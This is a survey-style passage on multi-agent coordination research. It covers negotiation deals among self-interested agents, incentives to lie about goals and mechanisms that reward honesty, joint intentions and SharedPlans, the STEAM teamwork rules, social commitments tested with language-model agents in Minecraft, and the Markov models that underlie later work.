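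Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985), in *Deals Among Rational Agents*, gave the name *benevolent agent assumption* to the idea that agents have identical or non-conflicting goals and therefore help each other freely. They argued that it ruled out most of the interesting cases. An automated secretary arranging a meeting has to represent its owner's wishes against those of another secretary. Even vehicles from opposing armies may both gain by avoiding a fight. Rosenschein and Zlotkin (1994), in *Designing Conventions for Automated Negotiation*, later made the same argument about software agents on home computers, which would have to deal with other people's and companies' agents.

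### Deals as overlapping lists

In Rosenschein and Genesereth's framework, each agent simultaneously names a fallback action and an *offer group*, a list of the joint actions it would accept. The agents must carry out a joint action that appears on every list, and a fair arbiter picks one if there are several. If there are none, each agent takes its fallback action.

In the crate problem where a robot gets 5 for leaving its partner, robot A can safely list its favourite outcome, in which it leaves and B carries. It can omit the outcome where it is left holding the crate, and also "both alone", which it can have without a deal. It should list "both carry", which is worth 4. Adding this outcome can only help, because B will never accept being left with 0, so A's favourite cannot become the deal. B reasons in the same way, so their lists overlap only at "both carry", and each robot gets 4 instead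 of 3.

Binding promises let the robots reach any outcome that both prefer to their fallback, including outcomes that each would abandon if it could. The argument requires each robot to treat the other's list as fixed and expect it to be rational. Leaving out bad deals could be a mistake against a perverse opponent that accepts a good deal only from agents that also offer bad ones.

The lists work less well when several deals are acceptable. In a version of chicken, two agents get 3 each if both yield, but if only one yields, it gets 2 and the other gets 5. If both list all three outcomes, the arbiter's draw gives each an average of 3⅓. But an agent that expects the other to accept anything worth at least 2 does better to list only the outcome that gives it 5, and if both do so, there is no deal. Rosenschein and Genesereth suggest composite offers, which the other side must match exactly.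 For example, a fair draw between the two unequal outcomes would give each agent an average of 3.5, and neither could accept only the outcome it preferred.

### Plans that no group wants to leave

A payoff table does not show the steps of a plan. *On Cooperation in a Multi-Entity Model* (Tennenholtz and Moses, 1989) represents agents and objects as sets of *finite-state machines*, each of which is always in one of a limited number of states. A boat's state might be its location, and a person's might be "in the boat" or "on the shore". The agents' simultaneous actions determine the next state of every machine. Each agent has a goal, and the basic problem is to find a sequence of joint actions that achieves all the goals.

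Deciding whether such a sequence exists is *PSPACE-complete*. Problems of this kind need only a moderate amount of memory, but no known method solves all of them in a reasonable time. Planning for a single agent is already this hard in general, so adding agents does not move the problem into a harder class. The problem also stays in the same class if a limited number of agents may break down along the way, although the plan must then specify what the remaining agents do after each breakdown.

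Tennenholtz and Moses illustrate the model with three people on a lake shore. Alice and Bob want to go to X, Chris wants to go to Y, and the boat needs two rowers. All three can go to Y, where Chris gets off, and Alice and Bob can then continue to X. A benevolent crew would do this, but Alice and Bob would save effort by leaving Chris behind. Tennenholtz and Moses therefore ask which plans the agents would accept if each wants to reach its goal in as few actions as possible.

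They give three criteria. A plan is *trivially stable* if no other plan is better for someone and worse for nobody. It is *rationally stable* if no group has a strategy that makes some members better off and none worse off, whatever the outsiders do. It is *stable against deviations* if no group can improve its position in this way while the outsiders keep to their parts. The last criterion is the strictest, because a group that can gain whatever the outsiders do can also gain when they keep to their parts. The second and third criteria apply the previous section's two assumptions about outsiders to plans.

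The detour through Y is trivially stable, and no one person can gain by abandoning it. It is not rationally stable, because Chris cannot stop Alice and Bob from leaving together. The same is true of every plan that gets all three to their destinations. Chris has nothing to offer in return for the detour, and this model does not allow such an exchange.

### Dividing the work of a joint plan

In *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* (1996), Gilad Zlotkin and Rosenschein looked for exchanges that would give self-interested agents a reason to work together. In a *state-oriented domain*, a goal is a set of acceptable final states, and actions have side effects, so an agent can help or obstruct another without meaning to. For example, someone who takes the family car to a ball game empties the garage for a relative who wants to do carpentry there, but also leaves the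 relative without a car.

Most of their examples use blocks stacked in numbered slots on a table. Picking up or putting down a block costs 1, and an agent can hold only one block at a time. Suppose a white block is in slot 1 and a black one is in slot 2. One agent wants the white block in slot 2, and the other wants the black block in slot 1. Either agent working alone would have to move the obstructing block first, at a total cost of 4. If they work together, each picks up one block and puts it in the other block's slot, at a cost of 2 each.

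Often the work does not divide so evenly. A *mixed joint plan*, written $J:p$, is a joint plan $J$ with a lottery over who does which part. With probability $p$ the agents take the roles as listed, and otherwise they swap. If agent $i$ would pay at most $w_i$ to achieve its goal, which Zlotkin and Rosenschein call the goal's *worth*, and $k$ is the other agent, the utility of the deal is

$$u_i(J:p)=w_i-\bigl[p\,c(J)_i+(1-p)\,c(J)_k\bigr],$$

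where $c(J)_i$ is the cost of the role listed for $i$. The *negotiation set* contains the deals that give neither agent negative utility and that no other deal can improve on for one agent without hurting the other. It is non-empty exactly when some plan that achieves both goals meets two conditions:

$$w_1+w_2\ge c(J)_1+c(J)_2,\qquad \min(w_1,w_2)\ge \min(c(J)_1,c(J)_2).$$

The values the agents place on their goals must add up to at least the cost of the whole plan. Each agent must also value its own goal at no less than the cost of the lower-cost role, since no lottery can bring an agent's expected cost below that.

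For example, suppose the best plan has one role costing 2 and another costing 6, and the goals are worth 3 to agent 1 and 6 to agent 2. The goals are worth 9 in total and the plan costs 8, which leaves 1 to share. Zlotkin and Rosenschein choose the deal with the highest product of utilities, as in Nash's bargaining solution. Agent 1 takes the role costing 2 with probability 7/8, and each agent's expected utility is 1/2. The agent whose goal is worth more to it does most of the work on average, so each agent has a reason to understate what its goal is worth.

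### Gains from conflicting goals

When no state satisfies both agents, they can still toss a coin for whose goal to pursue. They can often do better by working together before the toss. Suppose both want to reverse a stack of two blocks, but one wants a third block moved left and the other wants it moved right. Each goal is worth 12 and would cost one agent 10, of which 8 goes on reversing the stack. Tossing the coin at once gives each an expected utility of ½(12 − 10) = 1. If they first reverse the stack together, at a cost of 2 each, the winner needs to spend only 2 more, and each can expect

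$$\tfrac12(12-2)-2=3.$$

(The paper prints 4 here, but its own definition gives 3.) This is a *semi-cooperative deal*, which specifies an intermediate state, a joint plan for reaching it and the odds of the coin toss. It can make a goal worth pursuing when achieving it alone would cost either agent more than it is worth. If each goal were worth only 8 and cost one agent 10 to achieve alone, the same deal would still give each agent an expected utility of 1.

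Agents may even prefer such a gamble when they could achieve both goals. In a larger example, each agent's goal is worth 26 and achieving both costs each agent 24 on average, a gain of 2. If they instead do only the shared part, at a cost of 4 each, and toss a coin to decide whose goal to complete, at a further cost of 10 to the winner, each can expect to gain ½(26 − 10) − 4 = 4. With these costs, the gamble is better only while each goal is worth less than 30, because above that the risk of missing the goal outweighs the savings.

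In a *multi-plan deal*, the agents keep cooperating after the coin toss. They agree on two joint plans, one for each goal, and the toss decides which one they carry out together. The coin toss between incompatible goals described earlier is such a deal. There are two stacks of two blocks, and agent 1 wants to reverse one and leave the other alone, while agent 2 wants the opposite. They can't do any shared work before the toss, because any useful step for one agent spoils the other's goal.

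An agent working alone needs eight operations to reverse a stack. It must set both blocks aside and then bring them back in the opposite order. Two agents can each lift one block and put them down in the new order, which takes four operations in total. With each goal worth 10, the outcomes are:

| After the coin toss | Winner | Loser | Expected utility of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner works alone | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
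| Both work on the winner's goal | 8 | −2 | 3 | 6 |

Only one goal is achieved either way, so the total is 10 minus the cost of the work: 10 − 8 = 2 or 10 − 4 = 6. Although their goals remain incompatible, each agent does better with the other's help than it would alone. Alone, it would be certain to achieve its goal but would get only 10 − 8 = 2.

### If agents can break their agreements

The table also shows that if the loser walks away after the toss, the winner has to do all the work and each agent's expected utility falls back to 1. The agents therefore gain the 4 extra units only if something holds the loser to its promise, such as a fine of more than 2.

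Less ambitious deals have the same problem. In the mixed joint plan above, agent 1 has a one-in-eight chance of drawing the role that costs 6, although its goal is worth only 3 to it. Even a coin toss needs some enforcement, because the loser may still be able to reach its own goal for less than the goal is worth, if necessary by undoing the winner's work.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein explicitly assume that designers will build agents that keep public commitments, and they say that others can monitor this and enforce it if necessary. They also assume that each negotiation stands alone, so an agent can't lose future deals by breaking its word. They are stricter about the negotiation itself, where they want a strategy that no designer has a reason to abandon. They leave it to future research to study agreements that agents would keep without enforcement.

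Their assumption is reasonable in a warehouse whose operator can switch off a misbehaving robot, but it is harder to justify for agents of rival companies, the kind of agents that made negotiation necessary.

### Lying about goals

Agents can still lie before they reach a binding agreement. When goals are private, Zlotkin and Rosenschein have both agents declare them simultaneously and then negotiate as if the declarations were true.

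Suppose agent 1 wants a black block on a grey one in slot 2, and agent 2 wants a white block on a grey one in slot 1. Each agent values its goal at 8, and achieving it alone would also cost 8. A joint plan achieves both goals, with one role costing 2 and the other 6. Honest agents assign the roles by a fair lottery, which gives each an expected utility of 4.

Agent 1 can instead claim that it would accept any block under the black one. Achieving that goal alone would cost it only 2, so it appears unwilling to accept a higher cost, and the only acceptable deal gives it the role costing 2 and agent 2 the role costing 6. The only final state that satisfies both agent 2's goal and agent 1's false one also puts the black block on a grey one. Agent 1 therefore achieves its real goal with a utility of 6, while agent 2 gets a utility of 2.

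Side effects make this lie possible because agent 2 unknowingly achieves the hidden part of agent 1's goal. If agent 1 had to achieve that part itself, hiding it would save it no work. Agents can also lie profitably when their goals conflict. One may claim that it would accept an alternative that takes little work, even though it does not want it. The agreed plan still aims at the agent's real goal, but that goal appears to be worth less to it, so the odds of the coin toss shift in its favour. Zlotkin and Rosenschein could not find a mechanism that made honesty the best policy when goals were private.

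They had only partial success when goals were public but worths were private. If each goal in the same blocks example is worth 6, neither agent would achieve its goal alone at a cost of 8. Under their *strict* mechanism, negotiation ends if both agents declare worths below their stand-alone costs, so two honest agents lose a deal that would have given each a utility of 2. The *tolerant* mechanism lets them continue, but then an agent that declares 2 instead of 6 gets the lower-cost role and a utility of 4, leaving the other with 0. If both try this, their declared worths no longer cover the cost of the plan and they get nothing. The paper's conclusion refers to mechanisms that reward honesty about worth, but according to its own analysis, agents do not have an incentive to declare their true worths.

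### Paying for honest reports

These negotiations don't involve money, but a mechanism that uses money can charge agents for how their claims affect others. Ephrati and Rosenschein (1991), in *The Clarke Tax as a Consensus Mechanism Among Automated Agents*, proposed replacing negotiation with a vote that does this. Each agent states how much it values each option, the option with the highest total wins, and an agent that changes the result pays a tax equal to the value the others lose. Suppose A prefers one plan by 5 and B prefers another by 3. A's plan wins and A pays 3. If B claimed a preference of 6, B's plan would win, but B would pay 5 for something worth 3 to it. The group has to give up the tax money, because returning it to the agents could give them a new reason to lie.

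Plans that unfold over time are harder, because agents keep learning things that the planner cannot see. Cavallo, Parkes and Singh (2006), in *Optimal Coordinated Planning Amongst Self-Interested Agents with Private State*, use the example of a taxi dispatcher who wants to maximise total profit. Only the drivers know where they are, and a driver might lie about it to get more fares. Each driver's situation is a *Markov decision process*, a model in which an action taken in a given state earns a reward and leads to each possible next state with a known probability. In every period, the drivers report their states and the dispatcher carries out the joint action that is best for the group if the reports are true. The dispatcher then pays each driver $i$ the rewards of all the others:

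$$T_i=\sum_{j\ne i} r_j(\hat s_j,a_j),$$

where $\hat s_j$ is the state that driver $j$ reports and $a_j$ is the action assigned to it.

Suppose one fare would earn nearby driver A 8 and distant driver B 5. If both are honest, A takes the fare and earns 8, and B receives a payment of 8. If B pretends to be closer and gets the fare, it earns 5 and receives no payment. With these payments, each driver's income equals the group's total fare income, so each wants the dispatcher to have accurate information.

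This would bankrupt the dispatcher, who pays out the group's total reward $n-1$ times when there are $n$ drivers. Cavallo and colleagues therefore charge each driver $(1-\gamma)V_{-i}(s^0)$ per period, where $V_{-i}(s^0)$ is the total reward that the other drivers can expect from the optimal plan, calculated from the known starting state $s^0$, and $\gamma$ is the factor by which a reward loses value with each period of delay. Over time, the charges add up to $V_{-i}(s^0)$, which cancels the payments on average. The charges do not weaken the incentive to be honest, because no report can change them. Honest reporting is then a *Markov perfect equilibrium*, meaning that whatever has happened so far, it is each driver's best strategy if the others report honestly from then on.

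The result holds only if the dispatcher knows the starting state, has a correct model of every driver, and can enforce both actions and payments, and if all drivers discount the future at the same rate. Payments balance only on average, and a driver can lose money. In one example, an agent earns 0.4 per period and pays a charge of 0.5, because another agent had an even chance of earning 1 per period or nothing. If the other agent earns nothing, the first loses 0.1 in every later period and would like to quit. The payments make it honest, but only a binding agreement keeps it in the scheme. If everyone returns to a known state each morning, agents can sign up for one day at a time, which shortens the commitment but does not remove it.

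Payments can also give agents a reason to break an agreement. In *Creating incentives to prevent intentional execution failures*, Zhang and de Weerdt describe an agent whose goal is worth 10. Its own action costs it 8, and it needs a second agent to perform another action, which costs that agent 1. A standard payment rule gives the helper 2. If the money arrives before the work, the helper earns 1 by doing the job and 2 by not doing it. Zhang and de Weerdt propose paying according to what actually happens, fining any agent caught failing on purpose and compensating those it has harmed. Honesty is then each agent's best choice if the others are honest too. They prove that even a mechanism that detects every deliberate failure cannot both always pick the best plan and give a stronger guarantee of honesty, unless it can also verify all the agents' private information.

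Agents may also claim abilities they do not have. Van der Krogt, de Weerdt and Zhang, in *Of Mechanism Design and Multiagent Planning*, show that standard payments discourage agents from misstating values or hiding actions they can perform, but not from promising actions they cannot perform. They ask every agent for a deposit equal to the total reward of all the goals, and an agent loses its deposit if its part of the plan fails because of a false claim. The deposit is large enough to deter false claims, but it may be far more than a small participant can afford.

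All these guarantees can fail when the planner cannot find the best plan. An agent whose income depends on the group's result may then lie to steer a weak planner towards a better solution. Optimal planning is slow, and calculating payments can multiply the work. *Scalable Mechanism Design for Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2024) deals with self-interested agents that need routes without collisions. Its optimal mechanism solves the routing problem once for everyone and then once more for each agent, leaving that agent out, so 100 agents require 101 solutions. The paper also offers two mechanisms whose payments take less computation. Honesty is still each agent's best strategy under these mechanisms, but they do not guarantee the best set of routes.

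## From 1990: what a team needs in order to commit to a joint plan

Payments and deposits are meant for agents that want different things. Agents that want the same thing can also fail, because they find out about the plan's progress at different times. Suppose two robots with one owner are collecting parts for an order, and one learns that the customer has cancelled. It drops the goal and returns to its charger, while the other keeps collecting parts.

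*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) illustrates the problem with two cars. A leads and B follows until B knows the way home. Each intends to do its part as long as the other does, and both know this. If A realises that it doesn't know where B lives, it has to give up leading, and nothing in the agreement stops it from speeding away. If B recognises a street, it can pull over without telling A.

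The convoy can break up even if neither of these things happens. If A makes an unexpected turn, B may conclude that A is lost and make other plans. If B stops with engine trouble, A may conclude that B knows the way and drive on. B may be afraid to stop because it can't be sure how A will interpret the stop. Drivers in ordinary traffic also coordinate by following signs and rules, but Cohen and Levesque point out in *Teamwork* (1991) that nobody would call that teamwork.

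### From intentions to joint intentions

The philosopher Michael Bratman treated intentions as commitments that guide later decisions. Jennings explains in *Commitments and conventions* (1993) that an agent with limited time to think cannot keep weighing all its desires, so at some point it must settle on one aim. A robot that has settled on moving a crate at noon must then work out how to do it, and should turn down jobs that would keep it elsewhere at that time.

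Cohen and Levesque made this precise in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (1990) by specifying when an agent may drop a goal. An agent has a *persistent goal* $p$, held for a reason $q$, if it believes that $p$ is false and wants it to become true. It must keep wanting this until it believes that $p$ is true, that $p$ will never be true, or that $q$ no longer holds. An agent intends an action if it has a persistent goal of having done the action while believing throughout that it was doing it.

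Replacing belief with *mutual belief* is not enough to extend this to a team. Two agents mutually believe something if both believe it, both believe that both believe it, and so on without end. The resulting definition requires both agents to keep the goal until they mutually believe that it is impossible, but an agent that privately learns that it is impossible must drop it. Letting them drop the goal as soon as mutual belief fails would be no better, since any doubt about the other agent would then end the agreement.

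Levesque and colleagues therefore require something weaker of each member. Let $B_x p$ mean that agent $x$ believes $p$, $G_x p$ that it wants $p$ to be true at some point, $M p$ that the agents mutually believe $p$, and $\Box\neg p$ that $p$ will never be true. Agent $x$ has $p$ as a *weak goal* if

$$(\neg B_x p\wedge G_x p)\;\vee\;(B_x p\wedge G_x M p)\;\vee\;(B_x\Box\neg p\wedge G_x M\Box\neg p).$$

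In other words, the agent is still pursuing $p$, or it believes that $p$ is achieved or impossible and wants both agents to know this. Two agents are *jointly committed* to $p$, for a reason $q$, if they meet three conditions:

1. They mutually believe that $p$ is currently false.
2. They mutually believe that both want $p$ to become true.
3. Until they mutually believe that $p$ is true, that it will never be true or that $q$ no longer holds, they mutually believe that each has $p$ as a weak goal.

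An agent that privately discovers that the goal is achieved or impossible can therefore stop pursuing it, but is then committed to letting its partner know. The partner can keep working without constantly checking, because it can expect to hear if the work becomes pointless. A later version of the theory, which Tambe uses in *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997), extends this duty to goals that have become irrelevant, such as the cancelled order.

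A *joint intention* is a joint commitment to do something while mutually believing throughout that the team is doing it. It commits each agent to the whole action, but each agent's commitment to its own part depends on what the other does. If one agent cannot lift its end of a piano, the other may refuse to lift, since lifting one end would achieve nothing. The theory also predicts when agents will need to communicate. In the convoy, A signals when it is time to start, B signals when it knows the way, and until B signals, A assumes that B is still following.

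### Committing to an unfinished plan

Agents with a joint intention may still choose different ways of achieving the goal, and their choices can cancel each other out, so they also need to agree on a plan. Barbara Grosz and Candace Sidner had modelled such agreements as *SharedPlans*, but Levesque and colleagues thought the 1990 version of this model failed in cases like the convoy. Grosz and Kraus revised and extended it in *Collaborative plans for complex group action* (1996).

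The main example is a dinner. Kate makes the appetiser, Dan makes the lasagne, and they make the dessert together. They don't need to know all the details of each other's dishes, but they cannot both use the same pan at once. They do need to agree on how to make the dessert. They can also start before the plan is complete. For example, Kate may have decided on mushroom puffs but not yet chosen a recipe.

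Grosz and Kraus distinguish *intending to* do something from *intending that* something happen. Dan intends to make the lasagne and intends that Kate succeed with the appetiser. The second intention gives him a reason to leave her the pan she needs and to tell her about possible conflicts.

In a *full SharedPlan*, the members mutually believe that they all intend that the group do the action, and they agree on a recipe, or list of steps. For every step, some member or subgroup has a complete plan. The others believe that this member or subgroup can carry out the step, and intend that it succeed. Most teams have only a *partial SharedPlan*, in which the recipe may be incomplete, a step may be unassigned, or the members may not yet have the necessary mutual beliefs.

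According to Grosz and Kraus, the original SharedPlans model had three gaps. It assumed that every group action divided directly into individual actions, it did not commit agents to their partners' success, and it did not properly describe agents with incomplete recipes. They argued that each rival model had at least one of these gaps, and described their revised model as more general than that of Levesque and colleagues. Their criticism is strongest on incomplete plans and on subgroups with plans of their own. Joint intentions do give agents some concern for their partners, since an agent committed to the whole action will not deliberately make its partner's part impossible.

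Tambe notes that joint intentions explain some communication more simply than SharedPlans does. If an agent finds out that the team has completed a step, its joint commitment already requires it to tell the others. Under SharedPlans, it must first work out that the team cannot take the next step unless everyone knows. But this extra reasoning can also help the agent identify what else the others need to know. For example, helicopter scouts should report that they have finished scouting and where the enemy is.

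A later paper, *The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity*, argues that group planning differs most from individual planning in how intentions change. Collaborators must coordinate plan revisions that an individual could make alone.

### When to reconsider, and whom to tell

Jennings separates *commitments*, which are pledges to act, from *conventions*, which are rules for reconsidering those pledges. Cohen and Levesque had built one set of rules into their definition of commitment. Keeping the rules separate lets a designer adapt them to the task without changing the definition of a commitment.

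One of Jennings's examples is a convention for a network that can carry only a limited number of messages. Under this convention, an agent that achieves its goal informs everyone with related work. An agent that gives up informs those whose work depends strongly on its own, and informs the rest only if the network is not overloaded. Members of a team need at least a basic convention, under which they must tell the others if their commitment to the goal or the team changes, and reconsider their own position if another member's commitment changes.

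Agents can also reconsider too often. Jennings describes experiments by David Kinny and Michael Georgeff in which "bold" agents, which never reconsidered their plans, did better than "normal" ones, which did better than "cautious" ones. This order held at every rate of environmental change they tested. Jennings adds, however, that a more sophisticated convention becomes much more useful when conditions are uncertain and change rapidly.

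Jennings's own model, *joint responsibility*, commits agents to an agreed plan as well as to the goal. If the plan won't work, or someone has not carried it out properly, the agents drop it and look for a new one, first with the same members and then with a different team. They give up the goal only if they find no new plan. Jennings implemented the model in a system for managing an electricity network, a demanding industrial problem, and reported a high degree of coordination, even in the most unpredictable situations. Tambe observes, however, that the system appears to have been designed for a team of only three agents.

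### Promises that fit into a schedule

In *generalised partial global planning* (GPGP), a commitment is a promise that another agent can use in its schedule. In *Designing a Family of Coordination Algorithms*, Decker and Lesser (1995) give each agent a scheduler, which decides what to do and when, and a separate coordination module, which makes promises and turns them into constraints on the schedule.

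Suppose agent Y can do a task whose result would help agent X with one of X's tasks. Y first uses its scheduler to check that it can finish by time 7 with a quality score of at least 45. It then promises X the result by time 8, because messages take one unit of time to arrive. X can now schedule its task for time 8 or later. Another mechanism handles duplicated work. If both agents could do the same task, one commits to it and tells the other. If both commit, the mechanism cancels one of the commitments.

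When an agent cannot keep all its promises, its scheduler returns several possible schedules, lists the promises each would break, and may suggest alternatives, such as a later deadline or lower quality. The coordination module then chooses a schedule and withdraws any promises that conflict with it.

GPGP avoids much of the reasoning about mutual belief by letting agents exchange deadlines and expected results. Decker and Lesser assume that agents believe one another and do not intentionally lie, so a promised deadline is useful only within a cooperative team.

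### Which messages are worth sending

Tambe developed the teamwork program STEAM after a series of failures in simulated military exercises in 1995 and 1996. The simulated helicopter pilots had instructions for coordinating in situations their designers had foreseen. In one run, the commander broke off an attack and flew home without the rest of the company. In another, a scout crashed into a hillside and the others waited indefinitely for its report. One pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle without telling its teammates, who then planned an unnecessary detour around it.

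STEAM instead gives every agent the same 283 general rules for teamwork, based on joint intentions and partly on SharedPlans. Before a joint activity, the leader broadcasts a request and the other members confirm. If the team does not form a joint intention within a time limit, the leader repeats the request. An agent must tell the team if it learns that the activity is finished, impossible or irrelevant. Designers also specify how the activity depends on each role. If nobody is assigned to scout, for example, the agents can recognise that they cannot continue and find a subgroup to do it.

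Following these rules literally would require a large number of messages, which can slow the team down or put it at risk. STEAM therefore compares the cost of a message with the expected cost of silence. Let $B$ be the team's reward for ending an activity together, $\tau$ the probability that the others do not already know that it is over, $C_{mt}$ the cost of the resulting miscoordination and $C_c$ the cost of a message. The team can expect $B-C_c$ if the agent communicates and $B-\tau C_{mt}$ if it does not, so the agent should communicate if

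$$\tau C_{mt}>C_c.$$

If there is a 10% chance that the others do not know, and the team would lose 50 points by miscoordinating, the expected loss is 5 points. A message is therefore worth sending if it uses up 2 points, but not if it uses up 8. In good visibility, the pilots do not announce reaching a waypoint, because the others can probably see this and little depends on it. They report enemy tanks because missing one would be very harmful.

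An agent may also be unsure whether an event really ends the activity. If the probability that it does is $\delta$, and a false alarm costs $C_n$, the condition becomes

$$\delta\tau C_{mt}>C_c+(1-\delta)C_n.$$

In practice, STEAM uses rough values such as "low", "medium" and "high" for these quantities.

Tambe tested the rule on teams of four helicopters under six conditions, including poor visibility and a higher penalty for sending messages. A "balanced" team followed the rule, a "cautious" team always communicated, and a "reckless" team communicated only when the penalty for silence would be very high. The balanced and cautious teams completed the mission under all six conditions, but the cautious team sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. The reckless team got stuck on the way to its battle position even under normal conditions. With more than six helicopters, the cautious team could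 no longer run in real time on the computer Tambe used.

In a second simulation, escorted helicopters carried troops. The reckless team completed the standard mission with one or two messages, far fewer than the balanced team, so the rule did not always find the fewest messages needed. But when the transport helicopters arrived late at the meeting point, the reckless team failed and the balanced team still succeeded.

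All three teams used STEAM's model of teamwork, so these comparisons test the message rule rather than joint intentions. The evidence for joint intentions is less direct. STEAM avoided almost all the earlier failures in test runs, and Tambe reused all 283 of its rules in the transport simulation without adding coordination rules. The simulated soccer team used only 110, because its players could not recognise well enough what their teammates were doing. The team finished third in the 1997 RoboCup simulation league, but this also depended on the players' individual skills.

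### What joint intentions take for granted

Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses proved that agents cannot attain mutual belief by exchanging messages if messages may get lost or their delivery times are uncertain. Suppose two robots, A and B, must lift a crate at the same moment, and any message may get lost. A proposes noon but does not know whether B has received the message, so B confirms. Now B does not know whether A has received the confirmation. If A acknowledges it, A does not know whether B has received the acknowledgement. However many messages they exchange, the sender of the last one cannot be sure it arrived.

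Levesque and colleagues avoid the difficulty by assuming that agents can always reach the mutual belief they need. They also suggest including an expiry date in the reason $q$ for the commitment, so that if both robots can rely on the same clock, they can end it without exchanging a message. Jennings accepts an approximation, in which agents promptly inform the teammates who are likely to be affected. STEAM repeats unanswered requests and takes into account the probability that others know, but Tambe leaves the general problem of unreliable channels to future work.

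These approximations are good enough when a lost message causes only a few wasted trips, but less satisfactory when acting alone would be dangerous. Later researchers formally calculated how much worse teams perform when they can't communicate.

Joint intentions also do not explain why a self-interested agent would comply. Levesque and colleagues argue that it is rational to join a commitment because one's partner will say if the work becomes pointless, and because the project would collapse if everyone quit at the first doubt. They compare this with the prisoner's dilemma, but a robot gains by pretending to be committed in that game, as it does in the crate problem, where it gets 5 for leaving.

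The argument works better when the payoff for leaving is 3 and doubt is the only obstacle. Levesque and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not help agents detect deception or recognise real commitment. By their definition, agents have no joint commitment if one of them even suspects that a partner is suspicious.

Self-interest can also weaken the duty to inform. STEAM weighs a message's costs and benefits to the whole team. If a message costs the sender 1 and saves its partner 5, an agent using STEAM would send it, but a self-interested agent with nothing to gain from its partner's success would not.

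### Public obligations between agents

*Social commitments*, which one agent owes to another, do not depend on a shared goal. GPGP's promises are social commitments, an idea that Decker and Lesser took partly from Cristiano Castelfranchi. Singh writes a social commitment as $C(d,c,p,q)$, meaning that a debtor $d$ owes a creditor $c$ the result $q$ if the condition $p$ holds. For example, a supplier may owe a customer a delivery if the customer has paid.

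A supplier can owe a customer a delivery without wanting the customer's business to succeed, and still owes it even after secretly deciding not to deliver. Anyone who can observe the payment and the delivery can tell whether the supplier has kept its commitment. This makes social commitments better suited than joint intentions to agents from different companies, whose programs outsiders cannot inspect. Agents still need a separate reason to comply, such as concern for their reputation or an enforceable contract.

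Recent systems connect these obligations to the messages agents send and the actions they take. In 2025, Amit Chopra, Matteo Baldoni, Samuel Christie and Singh presented Azorus, which combines commitments with communication protocols for agents programmed in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions.

*GenCoord* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies social commitments to pairs of language-model agents in Minecraft. In one task, agent A knows that someone has ordered a crafting table, but only agent B knows which of the two must make it. A should hand over wooden planks if B must make the table, or the finished table if A must make it.

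In GenCoord, A's message lists the steps that A will take and the steps that it wants B to take. A fixed program checks that the two parts fit together, including who hands over what, where and in which order. If they do, it creates two commitments:

$$C(A,B,\top,H),\qquad C(B,A,H,T).$$

Here $\top$ means "unconditionally", $H$ means that B has received the promised item, and $T$ means that the agents have achieved the agreed result. A owes B the planks, and B owes A the finished work only after receiving them. The program checks the agents' inventories to see whether they have kept these commitments. If A's proposal conflicts with what B knows, B can reject it or make a counteroffer, which A uses to revise the plan.

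Zhu, Yuan and colleagues compared their compact message format with two alternatives, using a small language model that ran locally. One alternative put the same information into JSON, a standard data format with longer labels. The other let the agents talk freely and then extracted the plan from their conversation. They measured success on 128 groups of tasks and costs on a separate sample of 40:

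| Message format | Success | Average output (tokens) | Median time to commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenCoord's compact format | 128/128 | 79 | 2.27 seconds |
| JSON | 128/128 | 268 | 7.07 seconds |
| Free conversation | 128/128 | 266 | 7.13 seconds |

JSON was almost as slow as conversation, so most of the time saved came from shorter messages rather than from structure alone. The difference was smaller with a larger DeepSeek model that ran on a remote server. GenCoord completed all 768 trials and took an average of 4.29 seconds to reach commitment, while conversation completed 766 and took 6.17 seconds. These results support GenCoord as a faster way to coordinate, but conversation completed so many trials that GenCoord had almost no room to improve the success rate.

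Longer commitments improved success on types of task that the agents had not seen in training. Agents that committed to several steps at once succeeded 98.1% of the time, compared with 91.3% for those that decided again after an intermediate step, and they made about a third fewer decisions. This is similar to Kinny and Georgeff's finding that bold agents did well, but the Minecraft worlds did not change during the task, so the agents had little reason to reconsider.

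Agents can also keep their commitments and still fail at the task. When B gave A correct feedback about who should do the crafting, the DeepSeek agents completed 419 of 480 trials. When the researchers replaced this with feedback that pointed to the wrong agent, the agents formed 403 commitments and kept every one, but completed none of the 480 tasks as specified. The checks could show that the agents had done what they agreed to, but the agreement was wrong.

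All the tests used two cooperative agents and reliable messages, so they do not show how GenCoord would perform if messages got lost or if one agent gained by breaking its commitment.

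## From 1994: planning under uncertainty and the cost of missing communication

STEAM compares the cost of sending a message with the cost of not sending it, but its designers had to estimate both. Calculating them instead requires a model of chance events, observations and rewards. AI researchers began building such models in the mid-1990s by extending the Markov decision process to several agents.

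In a *Markov decision process* (MDP), the model that the taxi dispatcher used for each driver, a single agent always knows the current state $s$. Taking action $a$ earns it $R(s,a)$ and leads to state $s'$ with probability $T(s,a,s')$. Since chance affects which states it reaches, its plan is a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every state. With $\gamma$ discounting later rewards as in the dispatcher's problem, the best policy earns

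$$V(s)=\max_a\Bigl[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,V(s')\Bigr]$$

from state $s$ onwards. *Value iteration* finds these values by starting with guesses and recalculating them from one another until they settle.

The most general extension to several agents is the *partially observable stochastic game* (POSG),

$$\langle N,\;S,\;\{A_i\},\;T,\;\{R_i\},\;\{\Omega_i\},\;O\rangle.$$

$N$ is the set of agents, $S$ the set of states, and $A_i$ the actions of agent $i$. The joint action now determines both the transition probabilities $T$ and each agent's reward $R_i$. $\Omega_i$ is the set of observations agent $i$ can make, and $O$ gives their probabilities. Simplifying the rewards or the observations produces the other standard models:

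| Model | Agents | Rewards | What each agent observes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDP | one | one | the state |
| POMDP (partially observable MDP) | one | one | a clue to the state |
| Markov game | several | one for each agent | the state |
| Multi-agent MDP | several | shared | the state |
| Dec-POMDP (decentralised POMDP) | several | shared | its own clue |
| POSG | several | one for each agent | its own clue |

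### When everyone can see the state

Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, brought Markov games from game theory into AI. Littman considered two agents with opposite interests. In each state they face a payoff table, whose entries include the value of whatever state comes next. If the agent chooses $a$ and its opponent chooses $b$, the entry is

$$Q(s,a,b)=R(s,a,b)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,b,s')\,V(s'),$$

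and the value of the state is the maximin value of its table:

$$V(s)=\max_{\sigma}\min_b\sum_a\sigma(a)\,Q(s,a,b).$$
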